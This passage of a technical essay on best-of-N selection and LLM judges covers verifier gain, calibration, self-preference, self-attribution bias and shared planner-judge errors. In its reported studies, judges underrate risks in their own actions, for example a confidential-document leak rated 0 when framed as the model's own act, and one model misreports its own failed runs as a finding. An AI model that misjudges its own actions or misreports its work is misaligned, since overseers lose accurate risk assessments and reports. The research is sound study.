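If f is greater than t, selection does worse than chance, as with the judge that favored short plans. Suppose such a judge accepts 60% of correct plans and 90% of incorrect ones. If p is 50%, choosing among four plans succeeds 40% of the time, although the pool contains at least one correct plan 94% of the time.

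*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested best-of-N selection with Cosmos Policy, a robot-control model, in the RoboCasa simulator. The selector that a robot could use in practice did worse than picking at random.

### Measuring what a judge adds

Verifier gain is precision minus p. It is 10 points for the lenient judge above and 32 points for the strict one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, introduced the measure to estimate the improvement from resampling until the judge accepts. Verifier gain is the limit of that improvement as the number of attempts grows, and it tracked the measured improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

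A second measure compares the judge with an oracle choosing from the same candidates:

share recovered = (selected − average) / (oracle − average).

Here "average" is the success rate of a randomly picked plan. With four plans, the lenient judge recovers 22.5% of the available improvement and the strict one 66%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this share oracle-gap recovery and uses it to locate the bottleneck. If the available improvement is large and the judge recovers little of it, the bottleneck is the judge. If the judge recovers most of it, further improvement has to come from better plans.

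The share recovered is comparable only between judges that choose from similar pools. The lenient judge recovers 30% of the available improvement with two plans but only 20% with sixteen, because coverage keeps rising after the judge's selections stop improving. The size of the gap also matters, since recovering 90% of a two-point gap adds 1.8 points, while recovering 25% of a twenty-point gap adds 5.

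Recent results for agents vary widely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes agents that make three or five attempts at each task in parallel and then verify their own attempts, which improved results on all six agent benchmarks tested. On a subset of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, selecting among three attempts recovered about 70% of the gap. The outside judge that Kwok and colleagues used recovered 38% of the gap on Terminal-Bench V2 and a quarter on SWE-bench Verified.

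*SWE-World* (2026) compares judges more cleanly, because the same agent produced the candidates for all of them. A single attempt resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues. With eight attempts to choose from, three trained judges raised this to 59.4%, 59.6% and 68.2%. The best judge, which predicts a test report for each patch before scoring it, beat the next by 8.6 points.

### False positives and hard tasks

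In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the tests used to select them. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests of two programming benchmarks, then used much larger test suites to determine which were correct. Among the accepted programs, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suites. If a strong model's single attempt succeeds more often than a weak model's accepted programs do, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, even with unlimited attempts.

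Iyengar's results on one of these benchmarks seem to contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues because they measure something different. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar measured how many wrong programs the standard tests accept, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and a weak model succeeds 10% of the time with f at 1.5%. About 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a strong model that succeeds 87% of the time with f at 31%, only about 4% are wrong. The tests catch a larger share of the weak model's errors, but it makes far more of them. The false positive rate depends on both the planner and the judge, so anyone who changes the planner has to measure it again.

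Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if the agent stops at the first acceptance and may give up without submitting anything. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost a set number of points, and giving up earned 0. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though attempts carried no penalty.

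The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted solution within a few attempts, so those that remain are mostly hard, and on hard tasks more of the accepted solutions are wrong. The researchers' own model of this has two kinds of task. The agent succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The judge accepts every correct solution and 25% of incorrect ones. Working through these numbers gives:

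| Attempt | Chance the task is easy, if the judge rejected all earlier attempts | Chance that a solution accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

By the third attempt, an accepted solution is more likely wrong than right, so if a false positive does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the agent should give up after two rejections. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found that they were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts.

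If an agent must always submit something, however, extra attempts never lower its overall success rate in this model, because the judge is better than chance on both kinds of task. They do lower the value of an agent that carries out a bad plan on a hard task it could have declined.

### What the formulas assume

The derivation assumes that each candidate is either correct or incorrect and that candidates for the same task are independent. Near-identical plans are not independent, so both coverage and the gain from selection will be lower than the formulas predict. The derivation also assumes that the judge answers only yes or no, whereas a judge that scores candidates can rank the ones it would accept.

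The most important assumption is that the judge's errors don't depend on the task. When they do, rates averaged over many tasks can make a useless judge look excellent. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 90% of plans correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A judge accepts every plan for an easy task and rejects every plan for a hard one. Across all tasks, it accepts 90% of correct plans and 10% of incorrect ones, so its precision is 90% and its verifier gain is 40 points. But it treats every plan for a given task alike, so choosing with it is no better than choosing at random.

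Iyengar found a milder version of this error when predicting the gain from using nine judging calls instead of one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 64 candidates, rates pooled over all questions predicted a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Estimates that kept each question's own candidates and verdicts together predicted 4.6.

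## Which errors of judgement change the choice

Best-of-N selection uses a judge's scores only to rank the candidates for one task. A judge can be badly wrong about how likely each plan is to succeed and still pick the best one, because an error changes the choice only if it shifts some candidates' scores more than others.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success. Of the plans it rates 70% likely to be correct, 70% turn out correct, and the same holds at every other level of confidence c:

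P(correct | s = c) = c.

Discrimination is how reliably the judge rates correct candidates above incorrect ones for the same task. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score needed for acceptance changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

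AUROC = (1 / mn) Σ_i Σ_j (1[s_i > s_j] + ½ · 1[s_i = s_j]),

where i runs over the m correct candidates and j over the n incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The four database plans show how far the two properties can diverge. Only Plan C, the one without a backup, is incorrect.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | AUROC | Chance of choosing a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
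| Gives every plan the average success rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Is nearly certain of everything | 97% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 1 | 100% |
| Is right on average but likes plan C | 70% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 0 | 0% |

The first judge is perfectly calibrated on these plans, since three of the four are correct, but choosing with it is no better than choosing at random. The second is far too confident but always picks a correct plan. The third has an average confidence of 75%, matching the success rate, but picks the one incorrect plan.

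AUROC reflects how well a judge selects plans only when it is calculated from pairs of plans for the same task. The earlier judge that accepted every plan for easy tasks and rejected every plan for hard ones had an AUROC of 0.9 across all plans, but only 0.5 within each task.

### Overconfidence that affects every plan alike

Suppose a calibrated judge gives plan A a 60% chance of success, plan B 70%, plan C 55% and plan D 65%. An overconfident judge that halves each score's distance from 100% would give them 80%, 85%, 77.5% and 82.5%, so plan B would still come first.

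Applying a strictly increasing function g to all the scores does not change the choice. If s_i > s_j, then g(s_i) > g(s_j), so the order, the top candidate and the AUROC all stay the same. If overconfidence distorts the scores only in this way, correcting it cannot improve the choice, however severe it is.

The argument fails if the function is not strictly increasing. A capped scale can give several candidates the same top score, which loses the information that separated them. In one case, a judge gave 10 out of 10 to 12 of 16 programs.

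The function must also apply to the final score. Suppose a judge scores two plans twice each, giving one 2 and 10 and the other 7 and 7. The second plan wins on average, 7 to 6. If the judge's scale were stretched at the top by squaring each score before averaging, the first plan would win, 52 to 49, even though squaring doesn't change the order of the individual scores.

### When the size of a score matters

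Agents also use scores to decide whether to act at all. Suppose a successful migration earns 1 point, a failed one loses 4, and stopping to ask the owner earns 0. Acting on a plan that succeeds with probability p is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%.

Both judges choose plan B, but their confidence in it changes what the agent does next. At the calibrated judge's 70%, carrying out the plan is worth −0.5 points, so the agent asks before acting. At the overconfident judge's 85%, the plan looks worth +0.25 points, so the agent runs the migration without asking and loses half a point on average.

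Overconfidence can change which plan the agent carries out if the agent stops sampling once a plan scores high enough. Suppose the agent writes plan A first and plan B second, and stops at the first plan rated 70% or higher. The calibrated judge rates plan A 60% and plan B 70%, so the agent carries out plan B. The overconfident judge rates plan A 80%, so the agent never writes plan B and carries out a plan with a 60% chance of success instead of one with 70%.

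A record of past scores and outcomes can correct both decisions. It would show that plans this judge scores at 85% succeed 70% of the time, and the owner could then raise the threshold. Recalibration doesn't change how the judge ranks the plans, so it can't improve the choice among them.

### Extra credit for long or familiar text

The errors that do spoil the choice favour some candidates over others. Write the judge's score for plan i as

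S_i = Q_i + c + b_i,

where Q_i is the score the plan deserves, c is an error common to all the plans, and b_i is an error particular to this one. The common error c drops out of every comparison. Plan C overtakes plan B when

b_C − b_B > Q_B − Q_C.

With the calibrated scores above, the right-hand side is 70 − 55 = 15 points. If plan C comes with a long, polished explanation and the judge adds 20 points for it, plan C rises to 75% and is selected. The other three scores are still correct, but the AUROC for the four plans has fallen from 1 to 0. The overconfident judge, by contrast, added between 15 and 22.5 points to every plan without changing the choice.

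The closer the candidates are in quality, the smaller the bonus it takes to reverse them.

Length is one well-known source of such bonuses. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of judges that favour longer answers, including one by Dubois and colleagues that used regression to remove the effect from a benchmark. A cautious reader of plans would ask whether the extra text adds a check or a backup, or only describes the same steps in more words.

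Judges can also favour familiar text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports Wataoka and colleagues' finding that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge itself assigns high probability. A database migration plan that follows the pattern of many online tutorials would therefore score higher, whether or not it suits the database at hand.

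### Preferring one's own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from another author. Familiarity may explain much of it, because a model's own text is made of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists other explanations. The model's output may really be better, the model may recognize its own writing, or it may consider a certain style good and so both write in it and reward it.

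Early measurements of self-preference could not rule out that a model scored its own output higher because it was better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models scored news summaries from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave a rival summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, the rival summary's normalized score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A fair judge would produce the same number if GPT-4's summary deserved the extra point.

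Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treated self-preference as an extra term in the Bradley–Terry model, like the advantage of coming first. The log-odds that a judge prefers its own answer to another are δ + b, where δ is how much better its own answer truly is and b is the bonus for being the judge's own. The researchers estimated b by comparing the judge's preferences with the majority verdict of three strong outside models.

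In ordinary self-evaluation, one model writes every candidate plan, so the bonus it gives its own plans mostly cancels out when they are compared. Some of the effect can remain because the bonus may not be equal for every plan. If it comes from familiarity, the model's most typical plan gets a larger bonus than an unusual one.

A model's bias toward its own work has its full effect when the pool also contains plans from other sources. Suppose a database engineer adds a plan that is better than the model's best plan by 1 on the log-odds scale. An unbiased judge choosing between the two would pick the model's plan 27% of the time. If the model is the judge and gives its own plan a bonus of 1.5 on the same scale, it picks that plan 62% of the time.

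Pools that combine several models' attempts are also mixed. Kwok and colleagues used an older Gemini model to select among software patches by MiniMax, Gemini and Claude models. Even a judge that wrote none of the candidates may not be neutral, because a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that judges favoured the output of related models.

### Preferring one's own wrong answers

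A model that prefers its own answer is judging well if that answer is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming problems, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

Most of the observed self-preference was legitimate, meaning that the model preferred its own answer when that answer was correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three kinds of task.

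When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a strong model and a weaker one disagree on 100 problems, and the strong model is right on 96 of them. If the strong model always chooses its own answer, it is right 96% of the time but also chooses all four of its wrong answers.

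A model that has just failed a problem may also be unable to judge anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the substitute over the correct answer just as often, then authorship has nothing to do with it. Their measure is the difference

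s_J(x, o_J, o_R) − s_J(x, o_K, o_R),

where the first term is the probability that judge J votes for its own wrong answer o_J over the better answer o_R, and the second is the probability that it votes for another model's wrong answer o_K over the same o_R.

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Only 10.4% remained. (The abstract attaches the 89.6% to the results that survive the control, but the introduction, the conclusion and the results for individual models all support the opposite reading.)

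The average hides large differences between models:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over votes for another model's wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
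| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

For Qwen2.5-72B, about a third of the apparent self-preference remains, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions. GPT-4, one of the first models reported to favour its own summaries, favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones.

The control is imperfect because another model's wrong answer might be more or less convincing than the judge's own. But when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

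For best-of-N selection, the bigger problem is the part that the control explains, which is the judge's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones on hard problems. The judge has this difficulty whoever wrote the answers, whereas a preference for its own writing mostly cancels out when the same model writes all the candidates.

The studies disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning first made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned first.

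### Stronger models and human work

Whether larger models show more self-preference seems to depend on the measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models showed less. Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than outside judges did, but for the 14B version the gap was only 2.1 points. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to prefer their own wrong answers.

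Roytburg and colleagues give a formula that reconciles the two:

bias = (1 − a) · w − a · (1 − r).

Suppose a small model compares its own answers with others, and its own answer is better in 30% of comparisons. It picks its own answer 50% of the time when that answer is worse and 70% of the time when it is better. It therefore wrongly picks its own answer in 35% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 9%, a bias of 26 points. Suppose a large model's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and it picks that answer 80% of the time when it is worse and 95% of the time when it is better. Its bias is 16 − 4 = 12 points. The large model is more likely to pick its own answer when that answer is worse, but its bias is smaller because its answer is worse less often. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability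 did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Recent models can also miss serious flaws in their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that misses such a flaw could prefer the flawed work to better human work, regardless of who wrote the flawed work.

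Style also seems to contribute to self-preference. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting every plan in a mixed pool in a common format is therefore a plausible precaution, provided the rewriting doesn't add or drop a step.

### Judging work in one's own turn

Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to rate the same item more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Unlike self-preference, it cannot be explained by style or quality, because the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

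Khullar and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a rating:

- In a fresh context, the item appears in the user's message, with no sign that the judge wrote it.
- In the same turn, the model writes the item and rates it within one response.
- In the next turn, the item stands in the conversation as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating.

They also varied who had really written the item. They report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they name eleven. The items included code patches, actions on a computer, essays and answers to multiple-choice questions.

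For code, the models wrote patches for real software issues that an older Llama model had failed to fix, and rated the correctness of each patch. The official tests determined which patches worked. Ratings in a fresh context separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn.

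The AUROC fell because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct patches. A uniform rise in the ratings would not have changed the AUROC.

The effect was strongest when the judge had actually written the item. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a conversation that presented them as its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats, so the formats themselves don't make ratings worse. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the model in some way recognizes its own answer. They also warn that developers who test a judge on other models' work will overestimate how well it judges its own.

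In a fresh context, telling the judge who wrote an unsafe patch had little effect on how it rated the patch's security risk. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about the risk of its code didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one test, the researchers planted code comments instructing the model to do something insecure, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one setting, self-attribution made the judge five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulation in which a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the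 other direction were five to ten times less common.

These were short, simple conversations. Whether the bias grows or shrinks over the many turns of a long agent task remains open.

### How this can harm selection

Suppose a judge in a fresh context gives a correct patch 8 out of 10 on average and a wrong patch 3, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The correct patch scores higher than the wrong one 99% of the time. If self-attribution raises the average scores to 8.5 and 6, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, and the correct patch scores higher only 88% of the time.

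The loss matters more in larger pools, because the correct patch has to outscore every wrong one. Suppose a pool of four patches contains one correct patch, and the scores of correct and wrong patches follow normal distributions with the same spread. The judge then picks the correct patch 97% of the time at an AUROC of 0.99, 82% at 0.92 and 76% at 0.89.

Khullar and colleagues did not, however, measure selection within a pool. Each model wrote one patch per issue, so their AUROC compares patches for different issues. If self-attribution raised the ratings of all patches for hard issues by the same amount, the AUROC over all issues would fall, but the ranking within each issue would not change. Comparing across issues may also help explain why the fresh-context figure is so high. Kwok and colleagues, whose judge compared successful and failed trajectories for the same task, measured accuracies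 of about 73% to 80%.

The multiple-choice test is closer to selection because the options all answer the same question. The model rated every option, chose one, then rated them all again, and it rated its chosen option higher than it had before. An agent that committed to plan C in an earlier turn might therefore be slow to abandon it when a better plan appears.

Some common ways of asking for a choice can trigger this bias. A prompt that tells the model to write four plans and name the best in one response uses the same-turn format. If the agent has already proposed plan C and the user then pastes in three alternatives, only plan C is in the model's own turn, so it alone may get the bonus. This is the worst case for selection because the other plans have no matching bonus to cancel it out.

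### Judging in a fresh context

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues suggest copying the task and the item into a new conversation and asking for the judgement there. For best-of-N selection, this means putting all the candidates in the user's message, in the same format, and leaving out the conversation that produced them. The same model can still be the judge.

A fresh context takes more computation. Software normally stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so a follow-up question in the same conversation takes little extra computation, while in a new conversation the model has to process the task and the candidates again. The new prompt also has to include anything the agent had found out about the database, or the judge will have less information than the planner did.

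Moving the plans to a new conversation doesn't change their wording, so a judge that favours long or familiar plans will still favour them. It also doesn't change what the model knows, so the judge will probably miss the date-format problem that the planner missed.

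## Errors that planner and judge share

Suppose the old database writes 3 April 2026 as 03/04/2026, but the new one reads that as 4 March. The model wrongly treats both formats as putting the day first. Most of its plans copy the dates unchanged, but a few happen to rewrite them as 2026-04-03, which both databases read correctly. When the same model judges the plans, it marks down the rewriting as a needless step that could introduce mistakes, and picks a plan that copies the dates unchanged. It would make the same choice if someone else had written every plan, so the cause is the error that planner and judge share, not self-preference.

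### A judge that is backwards on some tasks

Suppose half of all candidate plans are correct. On 70% of tasks, the judge ranks every correct plan above every incorrect one. On the other 30%, it misunderstands the task and ranks every incorrect plan above every correct one. On the tasks it understands, selection succeeds if at least one of the N plans is correct. On the others, it succeeds only if all N are correct. Overall,

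success = 0.7 · (1 − 0.5^N) + 0.3 · 0.5^N.

| Number of plans | Tasks the judge understands | Tasks it misunderstands | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 69.8% |
| 16 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70.0% |

Selecting among eight plans raises overall success by about 20 points, which would look good on a benchmark, but it lowers success from 50% to 0.4% on nearly a third of tasks. If one of those tasks fails, a second attempt that selects among eight new plans would also succeed only 0.4% of the time, whereas a second attempt without selection would succeed half the time.

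Generating more plans can't raise overall success above 70%, because each extra plan is another chance for the judge to score a wrong plan highly. In practice, the planner would probably write fewer correct plans for tasks it misinterprets, but the limit would still be 70%.

Repeated judging doesn't help on these tasks either, for the same reason it didn't help the judge that overlooked the missing backup. If a judge picks the correct plan over an incorrect one in 80% of comparisons on tasks it understands and 20% on tasks it doesn't, taking the majority of nine comparisons raises its accuracy to 98% on the tasks it understands and lowers it to 2% on the others.

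### Making the same mistake twice

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) measured shared errors in six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The models also solved those questions again without seeing their first answers, and in 79.0% of cases they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. Favouritism can't explain this agreement, because the models had no earlier answer to favour.

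Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers adjusted for some judges being lenient and some wrong answers being convincing to everyone. Every model still accepted its own errors more readily, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, odds 2.3 times as high would mean accepting 78% of its own. Misreading the image the same way when answering and when judging would produce this result, although familiar wording could also contribute.

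After five rounds with the judge's verdicts as feedback, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Medical images are a hard case, however, with false acceptance 22 to 34 points higher than on general image questions.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for self-evaluation depends on the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Spelled out, the argument is:

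1. Checking a proposed solution takes less work than finding one.
2. The model can do that work reliably.
3. The work doesn't require knowledge that the model lacked when it wrote the solution.
4. Therefore, the model can recognize many of its own failures, and selection will help.

Some puzzles take less work to check than to solve. A satisfiability problem asks for true-or-false values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause might be "a or not b". With eight variables and eight clauses, there are 256 combinations to search, but checking one combination means reading only eight clauses. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. But checking a matrix product usually means multiplying the matrices again.

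Even when the check is short, a model may be unable to carry it out. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation-verification gap, the improvement in a model's average success when a judge's scores reweight its answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the judge, J is average success, and f[w_g] is f with more weight on the answers that g rates highly. In self-evaluation, f and g are the same model. The gap resembles verifier gain, but it compares answers within each task before averaging across tasks, so it is zero for a judge that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones.

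Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% in a single attempt, and filtering by its own judgements raised this by 17.0 points. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing, although checking a solution only requires looking for repeats in four rows, four columns and four boxes. The researchers suspect that the models saw many examples of checking mathematics during training but few of checking Sudoku.

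Self-evaluation fails on factual questions for a different reason. If a model doesn't know who won an election, reading a proposed name may not help it judge the answer. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, but the gap stayed below one point for every model size. In a later study, Lu and colleagues also found that judges added more on Sudoku, satisfiability and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge.

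### Recognizing a fact without recalling it

Newer evidence suggests that models can sometimes recognize facts they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. Commercial models showed the same pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. At those rates, a score with a 50% chance of being correct would have an 87% chance once the model accepted it.

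Selection would probably gain less than that, because the researchers supplied the altered scores, and a model is likely to find its own wrong answers harder to reject. The researchers did not test best-of-N selection.

They also found that when they replaced an old fact with a new one in the training text, the models began to write the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge in this state might approve both a plan that uses a database's current commands and one that uses commands the database no longer supports.

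Plans also have many conditions to check, and a judge may check only the most obvious one. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in *When Verification Fails*, using false scientific claims whose main statement matched the evidence but which got a less prominent detail wrong. All eight commercial models rejected fewer of these than of ordinary false claims. On claims about charts, the share that Gemini 3 Flash rejected fell from 87.3% to 60.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 92.5% to 87.7%. A judge with this weakness might confirm that a migration plan copies all the data but miss that it switches over before the copying finishes.

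### Choosing among one's own answers

In 2024, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested directly whether models choose among their own answers better than they generate them. Each model sampled several answers to a question and then picked the best from a list. Their measure was

DG-DIFF = success of the chosen answer − success of a randomly picked answer,

which is the gain from best-of-N selection over a single attempt. The 14 models, all now old, included Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The tasks were school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions.

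In 54 of 56 tests, models were not reliably better at choosing an answer than at generating one. The two exceptions were gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points on trivia. Some models did worse when choosing. For example, Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 42.5% to 36.6%.

The result doesn't rule out small gains from selection, because the statistical test assumed no advantage unless the data clearly showed one. Four of the strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task, and GPT-4 Turbo already scored 93.6% in mathematics, so it had little room to improve there.

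A further experiment suggests why the models struggled to choose. When the researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models were much better at choosing answers than at generating them. They could therefore follow the instruction to pick an answer, but they had trouble with their own wrong answers, which were plausible enough to be mistaken for correct ones.

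### Judging oneself, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues compared self-evaluation with judging by other models. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks: satisfiability, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, commonsense questions, graduate-level science questions, and two sets of exam questions, one in science and one in social science. Each judge read a question and an answer, reasoned about them and wrote "correct" or "incorrect".

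Verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged other models in its family, and largest when it judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. They were usually more accurate judges, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

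To test whether similarity explains this, the researchers took 12 of the models and compared each pair's solutions using numerical representations of the text. The more similar the solver's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Among judges from other families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity increased.

However, part of the advantage of judging other families may come from the solvers' weakness. When a strong model judges other models instead of itself, the solvers are weaker on average, so they leave more room for improvement and their errors may be easier to spot. Song and colleagues found that a given judge adds less as the solver becomes stronger. Someone choosing a judge for a particular planner therefore needs a comparison that keeps the planner fixed.

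The study also counted a base model and its further-trained version as different families. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some pairs labelled as cross-family had a common origin. This could have made the benefit of using a judge from an unrelated family look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models less useful as judges of their own answers. The trained versions solved more problems than the base models, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and had lower verifier gains when judging themselves. They became better at judging answers from other model families, and Qwen3 improved most.

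The researchers attribute this to strong models already checking their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 outputs. An example shows how this could remove the gain from judging answers afterwards. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and its checking can detect 20 of the 40 errors. If it checks only afterwards, it rejects those 20, and 60 of the remaining 80 answers are correct, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. If it checks while solving and fixes the 20 errors, 80 of its 100 answers are correct. The other 20 are errors that its checking can't detect, so judging the answers again adds nothing.

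This explanation is plausible but untested. The phrases show that a model paused to check, but not that the check found anything. The four families also differ in many other ways. The study covered single answers from models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the much stronger models that now run agents, or to plans with many steps.

### Sharpening

Self-evaluation can still improve results without any outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the mechanism sharpening: shifting a model's output towards the responses it already rates most highly. In their notation, the sharpened model returns approximately

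argmax_y r_self(y | x),

the response y to task x with the highest self-reward. The self-reward can be a written judgement, but their theorems use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole response. A model can easily compute this for a given response, but finding the response with the highest value can be extremely hard. Best-of-N selection approximates the search by sampling N responses and keeping the most probable.

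Suppose 60% of a model's migration plans begin by stopping the service, and these are split evenly among ten versions, each with a probability of 6%. The other 40% begin with a backup, and nine-tenths of those are the same plan, which has a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it stops the service and produces a 6% plan. If it instead samples eight plans and keeps the most probable one, it finds the 36% plan 97% of the time, and if that plan is correct, the agent does better without having learned anything new.

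In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that keeping the most probable of 50 responses often beat taking the most likely token at each step. Using a model's own ratings to favor better responses, which they call sharpening, improves results only if the model gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them and rates the best responses highest.

When the model misunderstands the task, sharpening makes its error more consistent. Suppose it writes one of two plans, the wrong one 60% of the time and the correct one 40%. Keeping the more probable plan from eight samples succeeds only if all eight are correct, which happens 0.07% of the time. If the model wrote the correct plan 60% of the time instead, the same method would succeed 99.9% of the time.

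### A judge from another family

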